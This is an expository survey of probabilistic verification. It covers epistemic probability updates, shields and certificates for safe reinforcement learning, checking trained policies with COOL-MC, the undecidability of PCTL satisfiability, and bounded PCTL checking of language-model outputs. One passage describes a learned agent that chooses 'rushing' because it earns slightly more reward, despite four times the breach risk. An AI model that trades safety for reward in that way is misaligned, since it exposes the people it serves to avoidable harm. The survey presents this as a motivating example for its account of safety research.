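All these models have finitely many states, so they can't represent a continuous quantity such as temperature. In 2009, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Sack extended the logics of Kooi and of van Benthem and his colleagues to general probability spaces, where only measurable sets have a probability. Baltag and Smets listed the axioms for infinite Popper models as an open problem.

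*Probabilistic Epistemic Updates on Algebras* (Conradie, Frittella and colleagues, 2018) changes the underlying logic instead. It deals with matters that people settle by a procedure, such as whether a contract is valid. A court that declares it has no jurisdiction may leave both "valid" and "not valid" unestablished. The paper therefore replaces the set of states with an algebra of propositions in which "$p$ or not $p$" need not be true. An agent with little evidence either way can then give both $p$ and its negation a low probability, whereas in ordinary probability theory the two must add up to 1.

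To extend the product update to such algebras, Conradie and colleagues split it into two steps. The first forms all pairs of states and events with their unnormalised weights. The second removes the impossible pairs and rescales the rest. Each step has an algebraic counterpart, and the resulting logic has a complete set of axioms. In their version, events can also change facts, as signing a contract does. They require every state and event to have positive probability so that the update is always defined. Baltag and Smets wanted to avoid this restriction.

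### Beliefs about beliefs, and what they cost

The advantage over Bayes' rule alone is clearest when several agents learn different things from one event. Van Benthem and colleagues describe someone who watches a coworker read a letter about a grant. Suppose the agency accepts one proposal in five, Ann reads the letter, and from her expression alone Bob would give acceptance a probability of 0.75. After a single update, Ann is certain of the result and Bob's credence in an acceptance is $0.15/0.35 \approx 0.43$. The updated model also represents Bob's knowledge that Ann knows the result.

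Agents can also learn from each other's credences. Suppose someone draws one of four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ann is told only whether the number is at most 2, and Bob only whether it is 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The card is a 1, and they want to know whether it is "1 or 4":

1. Ann announces a credence of 1/2. Bob learns nothing, because she would have said this whatever the card.
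2. Bob announces 1/3, which tells everyone that the card isn't a 4. Ann had already ruled that out, so her credence doesn't change.
3. Ann announces 1/2 again. With a 3 she would now have said 0, so Bob rules out the 3, and his credence rises to 1/2.

Ann's second announcement repeats the words of her first but has a different effect because the model has changed. The final agreement is an instance of Robert Aumann's theorem that people with the same prior must have the same credence in something if their credences are common knowledge. Demey and Kooi name this theorem as another application of the logic.

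A Bayesian could get the same results by conditioning in a space of entire conversations, but would first have to construct that space, whereas the rule of van Benthem and colleagues builds it one event at a time. They regard choosing the right space, more than the arithmetic, as the main difficulty in reasoning under uncertainty.

The modeller has to supply the rule's inputs. Switching wins with probability at least 2/3 exactly when the prior satisfies $P(c_2) \ge P(c_1)$, but the axioms don't determine which prior the contestant should have. The modeller also has to know how the host chooses a door. If this is uncertain, the model needs separate states for different kinds of host, with a prior over them. Estimating such probabilities from past shows is a task for statistics.

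The models also grow quickly. Suppose a coin is either fair or double-headed. A statistician needs to keep only two numbers, the current credence in each hypothesis. The product update keeps a state for every possible history, so the two initial states become 1,025 after ten tosses and more than a million after twenty. Translating formulas into equivalent ones without updates doesn't remove the problem, because the axiom for probabilities has a term for every combination of a precondition and an event, and repeated updates multiply these terms. The completeness theorem doesn't limit the length of proofs either.

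## Checking controllers that were learned, from 2018

A model checker can compute the best scheduler for an MDP if it has the whole model and the model is small enough. A reinforcement learning agent doesn't need a model. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its policy to increase the expected total reward. The policy is often a neural network that takes a description of the state and outputs an action.

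A trained network is a scheduler, so it turns an MDP into a Markov chain as before. But training optimises the reward, which may conflict with the safety formula, and nobody can tell how the network will behave by reading its weights. Suppose the reviewed agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching "done" and loses 0.03 for every step. Always proceeding gives an average reward of about $0.9875 - 2.48 \times 0.03 \approx 0.913$, while rushing gives $0.95 - 0.03 = 0.92$. The agent therefore learns to rush, with four times the risk of a breach. It also has to rush during training to discover that rushing gives a higher reward.

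### Shields

A shield is a component that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learning agent controls the inflow valve and tries to save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

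Alshiekh and colleagues derive such rules by treating control as a game against the environment. The game for the tank has 602 states. An algorithm finds the states from which the controller can avoid failure forever, and the shield allows every action that is certain to keep the system in those states and blocks the rest. The shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or correct the agent's choice afterwards. Correcting choices also works for a policy that has finished training. If the shield corrects actions during training, however, it has to stay in place later, because the agent may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield replaced.

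This kind of shield ignores probabilities, so it can't help the reviewed agent, since any attempt could end in a breach. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a model checker to compute the risk of each action, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. In "working", the risk is 0.0125 for proceeding and 0.05 for rushing. A threshold of 0.02 therefore blocks rushing but allows proceeding. A threshold of 0.01 would block both and leave the agent with no permitted action.

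To avoid this, Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one. For a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the shield allows an action $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(a) \le \text{risk of the safest action}.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, it blocks rushing because 0.025 exceeds 0.0125, and it always allows the safest action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fixed threshold. If no action meets it, the shield allows actions whose risk is within a set margin of the lowest.

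Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player collects dots in a maze and has to avoid ghosts. The risk of being caught depends on where the player and the ghosts are but not on which dots remain. Leaving out the dots reduces one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. Even this is too many to check at once, so Storm looked only ten steps ahead from each position and treated each ghost separately. The win rates over 300 training games were:

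| Maze | Ghosts | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead often isn't enough to keep the player from being surrounded. In a second experiment, with a simulated forklift in a warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 0.16 to 0.71. Both experiments used a simple learning agent with a few hand-chosen inputs (three in PAC-MAN) rather than a neural network.

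### Small risks that add up

Such a shield limits the risk of each decision, but not the risk of a whole run. Suppose an agent has ten tasks and can do each one either without risk or by a shortcut that has a 0.01 chance of a breach. A shield with a threshold of 0.02 allows every shortcut, because it calculates the risk of each one as if the agent will behave safely from then on. An agent that takes all ten shortcuts commits at least one breach with probability $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$.

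*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can solve this problem without also blocking some safe policies. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two jobs an agent gets, and its risk of a breach may be at most 0.5. It can do either job safely or recklessly, and recklessness always ends in a breach. An agent that would be reckless in only one job has a risk of 0.5 and meets the limit, but one that would be reckless in both has a risk of 1. During a run, the shield has information only about the job that came up. Blocking recklessness in that job may interfere with an agent that meets the limit, but allowing recklessness in both jobs lets through an agent that doesn't. With a limit of 0 there is no conflict, because the shield can block every action that carries any risk.

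Heck and colleagues therefore aim for a shield that is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. In the example, such a shield could allow recklessness in the first job but not in the second. Their algorithm builds the shield from recorded choices, allowing a choice only if the worst agent the shield would then permit still meets the limit. The algorithm can also work while the agent operates, but it must wait until a run ends to update the shield. Otherwise it could approve recklessness in whichever job came up, and the total risk would again be 1.

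The experiments compared several shields on simulated tasks. In a power-management task with a risk limit of 0.01, an agent that ignored safety had a risk of 0.479. One shield, which limits how far each action's risk may exceed the lowest possible risk, allowed every action, so the risk stayed at 0.479. The new shield, which is built during operation, reduced the risk to 0.010 and allowed 79 per cent of actions, compared with 77 per cent for a shield that permits only the safest actions. In a drone-delivery task with a limit of 0.2, the new shield allowed 54 per cent of actions and the safest-actions shield allowed 21 per cent. The largest model had about 87,000 states, and the new shield could handle around 900 decisions a second on it.

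The impossibility proof assumes that the shield observes only the agent's actions on the current run. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the agent also declares how much risk it reserves for each possible next state. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the limit, and the expected budget after each step must not exceed the budget before that step.

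Suppose the reviewed agent's limit is 0.03. Rushing at once requires a budget of 0.05, so the shield blocks it. If the agent proceeds, it commits a breach with probability 0.01, which leaves a budget of $(0.03 - 0.01)/0.99 \approx 0.0202$ for "check". Accepted work needs no budget, so the agent can reserve all of this for a rejection. A rejection has probability 0.2, so the budget after it is $0.0202/0.2 \approx 0.101$, which is enough to rush. The agent's overall risk is about 0.02, as computed earlier for this scheduler. If the shield uses exact risk values, it blocks no policy that meets the limit, because each such policy corresponds to some way of dividing the budget.

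### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the model. If the tank's valve lets in 3 litres per second when the model assumes at most 2, opening it at 93 litres can make the tank overflow. An error in an estimated probability can also invalidate a guarantee. The earlier log of 300 visits to "working" contained no breach, so a shield that uses the observed frequencies would treat proceeding as risk-free.

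Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead compute the budgets for a robust MDP with intervals estimated from samples. They tested this on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields based on observed frequencies often missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it whenever the algorithm could construct one, but with too few samples it sometimes failed to do so because no policy met the limit in the worst case. The agents also received less reward under the robust shields until samples were plentiful.

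Each measurement of safety used 15 episodes and three training runs, too few to detect a breach that happens once in a hundred episodes. The proof is stronger evidence. It shows that every policy the shield allows meets the limit if the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they were set to do with 95 per cent confidence in these experiments.

Brorholt and colleagues update the shield while the agent learns. They assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities aren't. A robust shield can then prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. For the log with 20 rushes and no breach, the upper limit on the breach rate was 0.133. This exceeds a threshold of 0.02, so a robust shield with that threshold blocks rushing and no more rushes are logged. An optimistic shield uses the lower end of the interval and allows rushing, which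 produces the missing data but risks a breach.

### Checking a finished policy

One can also check a policy after training. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects reinforcement learning to Storm to do this. For example, a network might drive a taxi that must not run out of fuel. COOL-MC gives the network the start state and receives an action. It then adds only the states to which this action can lead, and repeats the process for each new state until no more appear. This produces the Markov chain induced by the policy, from which Storm computes the probability that the taxi ever runs out of fuel.

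The Markov chain induced by a fixed policy can be much smaller than the full MDP. If every state offers four actions with two possible outcomes each, there can be $8^{10}$ paths of ten steps, about a billion. A policy that picks one action in each state leaves at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The method doesn't analyse the network's weights, so a larger network makes each query slower but doesn't enlarge the chain. Most other methods for verifying neural networks depend on the network's size and architecture.

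The chain can still be too large to check, because even with fixed actions the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends the method to policies given by language models and lists further limits. The method requires a model of the environment in PRISM's language, finitely many actions in each state, and a policy that depends only on the present state. The result also applies only to the network that was checked, so the network must be checked again after further training.

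*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) checks policies for treating sepsis in intensive care. According to the paper, the underlying MDP is small enough for PRISM or Storm to check directly. COOL-MC added automatic labelling of hundreds of states with clinically meaningful properties, and showed which inputs the policy relies on. One input was the most important in 93.4 per cent of states, and removing it lowered the probability of survival more than removing any other. The survival probabilities are calculated from the model, so they predict patients' survival only as well as the model does.

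### A second network as the proof

COOL-MC cannot query a policy state by state when positions and speeds vary continuously. For such systems, researchers train a second network as a supermartingale that bounds the policy's risk of failure. For example, suppose a controller tries to reduce a deviation $x$, and each step either halves $x$ or increases it by 30 per cent, with probability 1/2 each. A run succeeds when $|x| \le 0.05$ and fails when $|x| \ge 1$. The function $V(x) = |x|$ is a supermartingale because its expected next value, $0.9|x|$, is never greater than its current value. If $x$ starts at 0.1, Doob's inequality shows that the probability of failure is at most 0.1.

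If $V$ is a neural network, its expected change has no such simple formula. A verifier can compute the change at the points of a grid and use a bound on the functions' slopes to cover the space between them. In the example, $V$ changes at a rate of at most 1 and its expected next value at a rate of at most 0.9. The expected change at any point therefore differs from the change at the nearest grid point by at most 1.9 times the distance between the two points. At $|x| = 0.05$, $V$ falls by only 0.005 on average, so every point must lie within about 0.0026 of a grid point. This takes about 380 points. With four coordinates, a grid with the same spacing would need more than 20 billion points, although it can be coarser where $V$ falls faster.

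The points where the test fails are added to the training data, and training and verification alternate until the test succeeds everywhere. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić call this a learner-verifier framework. Nobody has to trust the training, because a badly trained certificate fails the test.

Strict risk limits make the test harder. To prove a risk of at most $10^{-6}$, $V$ has to be a million times larger at failure than at the start, so it may be very steep. Thom Badings and three co-authors therefore use logarithmic certificates, because the logarithm of such a $V$ rises by only about 14.

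*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) addresses probability bounds for ω-regular properties, which can require that something happen infinitely often. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) connects certificates with value functions, the estimates of future reward or risk that many learning algorithms compute. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues rely on a similar connection for finite models. They use an upper bound on the risk in each state. One more step under the best action never raises this bound, even with worst-case probabilities. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers monitoring certificates while the system runs.

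### Formulas as training objectives

One can also derive an agent's reward from a temporal formula, so that the agent learns to satisfy the formula. For example, the earlier formula holds if the reviewer rejects the agent's work at least once before the agent finishes. The automaton records whether a rejection has happened, and the agent receives this record as an extra input. The agent earns 1 if it reaches "done" after a rejection and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is the probability that the formula holds.

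A formula such as "the agent returns to working infinitely often" needs a different reward, since no single moment shows that it holds. One solution gives a reward of $1 - \gamma$ on the first visit to "working", for some $\gamma$ just below 1, and multiplies the reward by $\gamma$ on each later visit. A run with $m$ visits receives a total of $1 - \gamma^m$, and a run with infinitely many receives 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, however, a run with only 100 visits receives 0.63 although it violates the formula. The reward matches the formula only in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

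Even with a suitable reward, the agent may not be able to learn to satisfy the formula reliably. For example, if its objective is "eventually done", it might have to choose between two doors. Behind the first, each step leads to "done" with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent waiting. Behind the second, each step leads to "breach" with the same probability. The agent satisfies the formula with probability 1 if it chooses the first door and probability 0 if it chooses the second.

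Suppose the learning algorithm samples a million steps and $p = 10^{-8}$. With probability at least 0.99, it observes no ending. Its data then look the same whichever door is right, so in at least one of the two cases it chooses wrongly almost half the time. Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem, because the same thing happens with a smaller $p$. A PAC guarantee requires a number of samples that depends on the permitted error, the confidence and the size of the MDP, but not on $p$.

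*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) uses two families of MDPs to prove that no infinite-horizon LTL formula is learnable with such a guarantee. A formula is infinite-horizon if no fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. The paper also proves that every finite-horizon formula is learnable. With a deadline of 100 steps, even the right door leads to "done" with probability at most $10^{-6}$, so choosing the wrong door lowers the chance of success by no more than that.

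Discounting has a similar effect without a strict deadline. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that an objective by Bozkurt and colleagues, which approximates LTL with discounted rewards, is PAC-learnable. An algorithm can compute the objective's value to any accuracy from finitely many steps, because later rewards add very little. But the guarantee applies to the discounted objective, not the original formula. If each step of waiting multiplies the reward by 0.999, the right door has a value of about $10^{-5}$ and the wrong one 0, so an agent that picks the wrong door is almost optimal even though it will never reach "done".

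More information about the MDP can make the original objective learnable. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives an algorithm that needs one additional parameter. In the example, a known lower limit on $p$ would be enough. If $p$ is at least 0.001, about 3,000 steps behind one door will show where it leads with 95 per cent confidence. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues don't know which transitions are possible, they similarly assume a minimum probability for every transition, because otherwise no number of samples could rule out one that hasn't yet occurred.

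## What no algorithm can decide about these logics

A model checker decides in polynomial time whether one given finite Markov chain satisfies a PCTL formula. Deciding whether any chain satisfies the formula is a much harder problem, called satisfiability, which stayed open for about 30 years. Satisfiability matters as soon as a specification has several clauses, because requirements that sound reasonable separately may contradict each other. A formula is valid, or true in every state of every chain, exactly if its negation is unsatisfiable, so an algorithm for either problem would also solve the other.

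An algorithm can decide whether a PCTL formula has a model with a given number of states. It treats the transition probabilities as unknowns, which turns the formula into a statement about real numbers that Tarski's algorithm can decide. A program can therefore look for a model with one state, then two, then three, and it will find a finite model if one exists. If none exists, the program runs forever unless it has a limit on the sizes it must check. Any computable limit would be enough, even one that grows as fast as the Ackermann function, a standard example of extreme growth, as Kučera notes in the talk *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for PCTL is Undecidable* (2026). CTL has a far lower limit, since every satisfiable CTL formula has a model whose size is at most exponential in the size of the formula.

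### A requirement that only infinite chains meet

Consider the requirement "with positive probability, the agent never commits a breach, although a breach always remains possible":

$$\mathrm{P}_{>0}\big[\mathrm{G}\,(\neg\text{breach} \wedge \mathrm{P}_{>0}[\mathrm{F}\ \text{breach}])\big].$$

The reviewed agent doesn't meet it, because the agent can avoid a breach forever only by reaching "done", where a breach is no longer possible. No other finite chain meets it either. In a chain with $N$ states, each state where a breach is possible has a positive probability of leading to one within $N$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest of these finitely many probabilities. The probability that a run stays among such states and avoids a breach for $kN$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which tends to 0 as $k$ grows.

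An infinite chain can meet the requirement if it models an agent that becomes more careful with each attempt. Let the first attempt end in a breach with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with probability 1/16 and so on. The agent avoids a breach over two attempts with probability $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac89 = \tfrac23$, over three with probability 5/8, and over all of them with probability 1/2. If it stops improving after 1,000 attempts, the risk per attempt stays near one in a million, and a breach eventually occurs with probability 1.

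The usual proof for CTL does not work here. Roughly, it merges all states that satisfy the same parts of the formula, which leaves a finite model. In the careful agent's chain, this merges all the states before a breach into a single state that leads either back to itself or to a breach. The merged model works for CTL because looping forever is a possible run. In a Markov chain, that run has probability 0 if the breach has any positive probability.

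### Restricted formulas

A formula can thus be satisfiable without having a finite model, so whether it has any model and whether it has a finite one are separate questions. *The Satisfiability Problem for Probabilistic CTL* (Brázdil, Forejt and colleagues, 2008) gives an exponential-time algorithm for satisfiability in qualitative PCTL, where formulas can only distinguish probability 0, probability 1 and values in between. It also proves the problem EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. The requirement above belongs to this fragment. Its models are infinite, but a finite description of one is enough to show that it is satisfiable.

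For formulas with other bounds, researchers looked for limits on the size of finite models. If every operator has a deadline, only a tree of limited depth matters. Křetínský and Rotar (2018), in *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL*, studied formulas without deadlines that use only "eventually" and "always". If such a formula has "always" as its outermost operator and has a finite model, it has one with no more states than the formula has symbols. This is because, in a finite model, at least one of the sets of states where runs finally stay must satisfy the formula. It is enough to keep one state from that set for each "eventually" and arrange these states in a circle. For example, a formula may require that, with probability above 1/2, both $a$ and its negation always have more than a 1/3 chance of coming true later. Two states that alternate forever,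 one where $a$ is true and one where it is false, satisfy this formula.

Chodil and Kučera (2021), in *The Satisfiability Problem for a Quantitative Fragment of PCTL*, covered further fragments, for which models with a doubly exponential number of states are enough.

Křetínský and Rotar report that Brázdil and colleagues proved PCTL satisfiability undecidable when the number of successors per state is also limited. This did not settle the original question, because a satisfiable formula of length $m$ always has a model with at most $m+2$ successors per state, so only a smaller limit can change the answer. *On the Hardness of PCTL Satisfiability* (2015) claimed a proof of undecidability without such a limit, but Křetínský and Rotar still described the problem as open three years later.

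### The results of 2024 and 2025

In their April 2024 preprint, *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable*, Chodil and Kučera announced that no algorithm exists for either problem. They published the two proofs separately. The finite case appeared at the LICS conference in 2024, and *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for PCTL is Undecidable* (Chodil and Kučera, 2026) is the journal version. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (Chodil and Kučera, 2025) proves the general case by a stronger construction.

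Both proofs encode counter machines. A two-counter machine is a finite list of instructions, each of which tests whether a counter is zero, chooses the next instruction accordingly, and changes the counters by 1. Such machines can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can predict their long-run behaviour in general.

In the finite case, every model of the formula contains a state for each situation the machine reaches. The formula always has a model, but it has a finite one only if the machine reaches finitely many situations, and no algorithm can decide whether it does. So no computable function bounds the size of the smallest finite model. The formulas can consist of just a condition on the start state and a condition that always holds with probability 1, neither of which refers to anything more than two steps ahead.

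This formula cannot settle the general case, because it is satisfiable whatever the machine does. The 2025 proof uses machines that can have several possible next instructions at a given step. Its formula is satisfiable if and only if some run of the machine returns to a given instruction infinitely often.

### A counter made of two probabilities

A state of the Markov chain has to represent both the machine's current instruction and its counters. Labels can represent the instruction, because there are only finitely many. The counters have no upper limit, so labels are not enough. The only unlimited information that a PCTL formula can detect in a state is the probability that a run from there satisfies some path formula. The 2025 proof represents each counter by a pair of such probabilities, $(v_1, v_2)$. It fixes a pair for 0 and a constant $\lambda < 1/4$, and adding 1 to the counter means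 applying

$$\mathrm{Inc}(v_1, v_2) = \left(\frac{\lambda}{1 - v_1},\; \frac{\lambda\, v_2}{1 - v_1}\right).$$

The full construction needs small values, but $\lambda = 3/16$ and the pair (0.5, 0.5) for 0 make the arithmetic easier to follow:

| Counter | $v_1$ | $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.05625 |
| 3 | 0.268 | 0.0151 |

PCTL can compare a probability only with a fixed number, so a formula can't directly require that the next state's pair be the result of a calculation on the present one. It can do so indirectly, through the probability of a move. To subtract 1, let the chain move with probability $v_1$ to a state whose pair is $(u_1, u_2)$. The formula then requires that the chain make this move and afterwards violate the first path formula with total probability $\lambda$:

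$$v_1(1 - u_1) = \lambda, \quad\text{so}\quad u_1 = \frac{v_1 - \lambda}{v_1}.$$

For a counter at 1, this is $0.375\,(1 - u_1) = 0.1875$, which gives $u_1 = 0.5$, the value for 0. A similar condition requires $v_1 u_2 = v_2$, which gives $u_2 = 0.5$.

The move must have probability $v_1$, which again is not a fixed number. The formula therefore adds the same extra probability to the move's probability and to $v_1$, and requires both sums to equal a constant $\delta$. This forces the move's probability to equal $v_1$.

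### Why one probability is not enough

The conditions restrict only averages over the possible next states. Suppose the proof used $v_1$ alone and the next state had to represent 1, so that its value should be 0.375. A model could instead move to a state for 2 with probability 5/8 and a state for 0 with probability 3/8. The average is

$$\tfrac58 \times 0.3 + \tfrac38 \times 0.5 = 0.375,$$

so the formula would still be true, although the chain no longer simulates the machine.

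We can detect this substitution from the second probability, whose average would be $\tfrac58 \times 0.05625 + \tfrac38 \times 0.5 \approx 0.223$ instead of 0.1875. In general, the pairs for 0, 1, 2 and so on are the corners of a convex region that lies above the line segments joining them, and a corner of a convex region is never an average of other points in the region.

Pairs below those segments represent no number. The formula excludes them by requiring a subtraction from every pair except the one for 0 and by forbidding values of $v_1$ above 0.5. For example, repeatedly subtracting 1 from (0.3, 0.03) gives (0.375, 0.1), then about (0.5, 0.27), and then a pair whose first value is 0.625, which is too high. Averaging doesn't avoid this, because an average below the segments must include at least one pair below them. Roughly, a finite chain would have a worst such pair, and subtraction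 would require a still worse one. An infinite chain may have no worst pair, so Chodil and Kučera complete the argument by taking a limit.

### No complete proof system

PCTL satisfiability lies beyond the arithmetical hierarchy. This hierarchy classifies problems by how many alternating phrases "there is a number" and "for every number" they need in front of a mechanical check. "The program halts" needs one, because it means there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped. Satisfiability needs the phrase "there is an infinite sequence", which no number of phrases about numbers can replace. Even a hypothetical device that answered every halting question would not be enough to decide it. Validity also lies beyond the hierarchy. Both results hold even for formulas whose only temporal operators are "eventually" and "always".

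It follows that PCTL has no sound and complete proof system of the usual kind, in which a computer can check each proof. With such a system, a program could generate all possible proofs one by one and so confirm every valid formula. First-order logic, the standard logic with "for all" and "there is", has a complete proof system even though its valid formulas are undecidable. In this respect PCTL is worse:

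| Logic and models | Can a program confirm every satisfiable formula? | Can a program confirm every valid formula? |
|---|---|---|
| first-order logic, all models | no | yes |
| first-order logic, finite models | yes | no |
| PCTL, finite chains | yes | no |
| PCTL, all chains | no | no |

Kozen's PPDL avoids the problem because it has no probability thresholds, and the logic of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo avoids it because its formulas describe a single distribution.

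No tool can detect every contradictory PCTL specification. A search for small models can show that a specification is consistent, and sound but incomplete rules can expose some contradictions. If both fail, the engineer knows only that the specification has no model up to the size searched. Replacing "always" with "for the next 1,000 steps", and giving all other temporal operators deadlines, makes consistency decidable, although the computation may still take too long. The results also rule out a general method for building a system from any PCTL specification that has a model.

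Checking a concrete finite chain is still decidable. *Verifying pCTL Model Checking* (Hölzl and Nipkow, 2012) proves in Isabelle/HOL that the algorithm behind tools such as PRISM is sound and complete. But other questions about a given finite model are undecidable or have no known algorithm.

### Choosing actions without seeing the state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a scheduler observes only a signal, such as a noisy sensor reading, rather than the state. Several states may share the same signal, so the best choice can depend on everything observed so far, even for "until".

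In the extreme case, the scheduler observes nothing, so its plan is a sequence of actions. The model is then a probabilistic automaton, which reads a sequence of symbols and accepts it with some probability. With only two states, this probability can store a sequence of any length. Suppose that reading 1 moves the automaton to state "one" with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it where it is, and that reading 0 does the same with state "zero". If $x$ is the probability of being in state "one", reading the bit $b$ changes it to $(x+b)/2$. Starting from $x = 0$, the sequence 1, 0, 1 gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. In binary, 0.625 is 0.101, so the probability records the whole sequence.

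With more states, such stored sequences can encode a computation. Azaria Paz proved in 1971 that no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic automaton, whether it accepts some sequence with probability above 1/2. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that planning in POMDPs without a time limit is also undecidable. With a fixed deadline, there are only finitely many plans to compare, so the problem is decidable. If rewards are discounted, an algorithm can approximate the best value as closely as desired.

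### Following the whole distribution

One can also ask how the probability distribution of a chain, which has no scheduler, changes over time. For example, a chain might have three states in a ring, and at each step stay where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise move to the next state. The probability of being in the starting state after 0, 1, 2, … steps is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.3125, 0.34375 and so on. It tends to 1/3, and one can ask whether it ever equals 1/3 exactly.

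Let $d_n$ be the difference from 1/3 after $n$ steps. Then

$$d_{n+2} = \tfrac12\, d_{n+1} - \tfrac14\, d_n,$$

with $d_0 = 2/3$ and $d_1 = 1/6$. It follows that $d_{n+3} = -d_n/8$, so a zero would have to appear among the first three terms. These are 2/3, 1/6 and −1/12, so the probability is never exactly 1/3.

The general question, known as the Skolem problem, is whether a sequence contains a 0, given its first terms and a rule that computes each later term as a fixed weighted sum of the preceding $k$ terms. *Model Checking Markov Chains as Distribution Transformers* (2024) reports that the problem is solved for $k$ up to 4 and open from 5 onwards. It may turn out to be decidable, unlike PCTL satisfiability, but a general algorithm for checking temporal properties of distributions would have to solve it.

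The difficulty arises even in small chains. According to *Skolem and Positivity Completeness of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2023), earlier work translated rules with $k$ terms into questions about chains with $4k+5$ states, so an algorithm for all 25-state chains would settle the first open case, $k = 5$. Deciding whether a probability always stays at or above a given value corresponds to the related positivity problem, which is to decide whether every term of such a sequence is at least 0.

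*A Probabilistic Logic for Verifying Continuous-time Markov Chains* points to an easier counterpart in continuous time, which is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true.

The difficulty depends on the threshold. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic (Extended Abstract)* (2016) notes that convergence settles comparisons with values away from a chain's limits. For the ring, $|d_n|$ is at most $\tfrac23 \cdot 2^{-n}$, so the probability is at most 0.375 from the fourth step on. To find out whether it ever equals 0.4, one has to check only the earlier values, which are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. For a threshold of exactly 1/3, which is the limit, convergence never gives a step at which checking can stop.

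## Language models and their agents

A language model generates text by drawing one token at a time, a word or a piece of one, from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. The same prompt can lead to a harmless answer once and a forbidden one the next time, so a natural form of requirement is "breaks the rule with probability below 0.01", which PCTL can express. The model can also be treated as a Markov chain whose state is the whole text so far, because the distribution of the next token then depends only on the current state. The difficulty is the number of states, since with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a prompt has more than $10^{22}$ continuations of five tokens.

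### Checking the next five tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks a pruned version of this chain. From each partial text, the paper's tool, LLMChecker, keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold $\alpha$, with at most $k$ tokens kept. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state that stands for every other continuation. The user supplies a function that turns each partial text into a whole number, such as a sentiment score, and the PCTL formula refers to that number. Storm then computes the probability.

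Pruning helps because language models concentrate their probability. On 153 prompts, the three likeliest tokens of Google's Gemma models together had a probability above 0.9 on average. Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach the same total. Some of the results for five new tokens were:

| Opening | Property | Model | Probability | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because" | the text leans male | Mistral-7B | 0.0365 | 255,085 |
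| | | Genstruct-7B | 0.0224 | 28,528 |
| | | Gemma-2B | 0.0020 | 16,913 |
| | | Llama-2-7b | 0.0003 | 188,108 |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | close match with the novel | Gemma-7B | 0.33 | 1,823 |
| | | Gemma-2B | 0.06 | 1,843 |

The Mistral result took more than 13 hours. Each result also holds for only one prompt. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with other words, the text was much more likely to lean male with "athlete" or "champ" than with "contestant" or "jock".

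For the gender formulas, $\alpha$ was 0.8, so pruning may discard up to a fifth of the probability at each step. After five steps, the chain is guaranteed to retain only $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$ of the probability, or less if the cap $k$ took effect. Some of the discarded texts may lean male, so the 0.0365 for Mistral is a lower bound, and the true probability could be as high as 0.71. Querying the probability of reaching any terminal state would give the exact gap between these bounds, but the published results don't include that probability.

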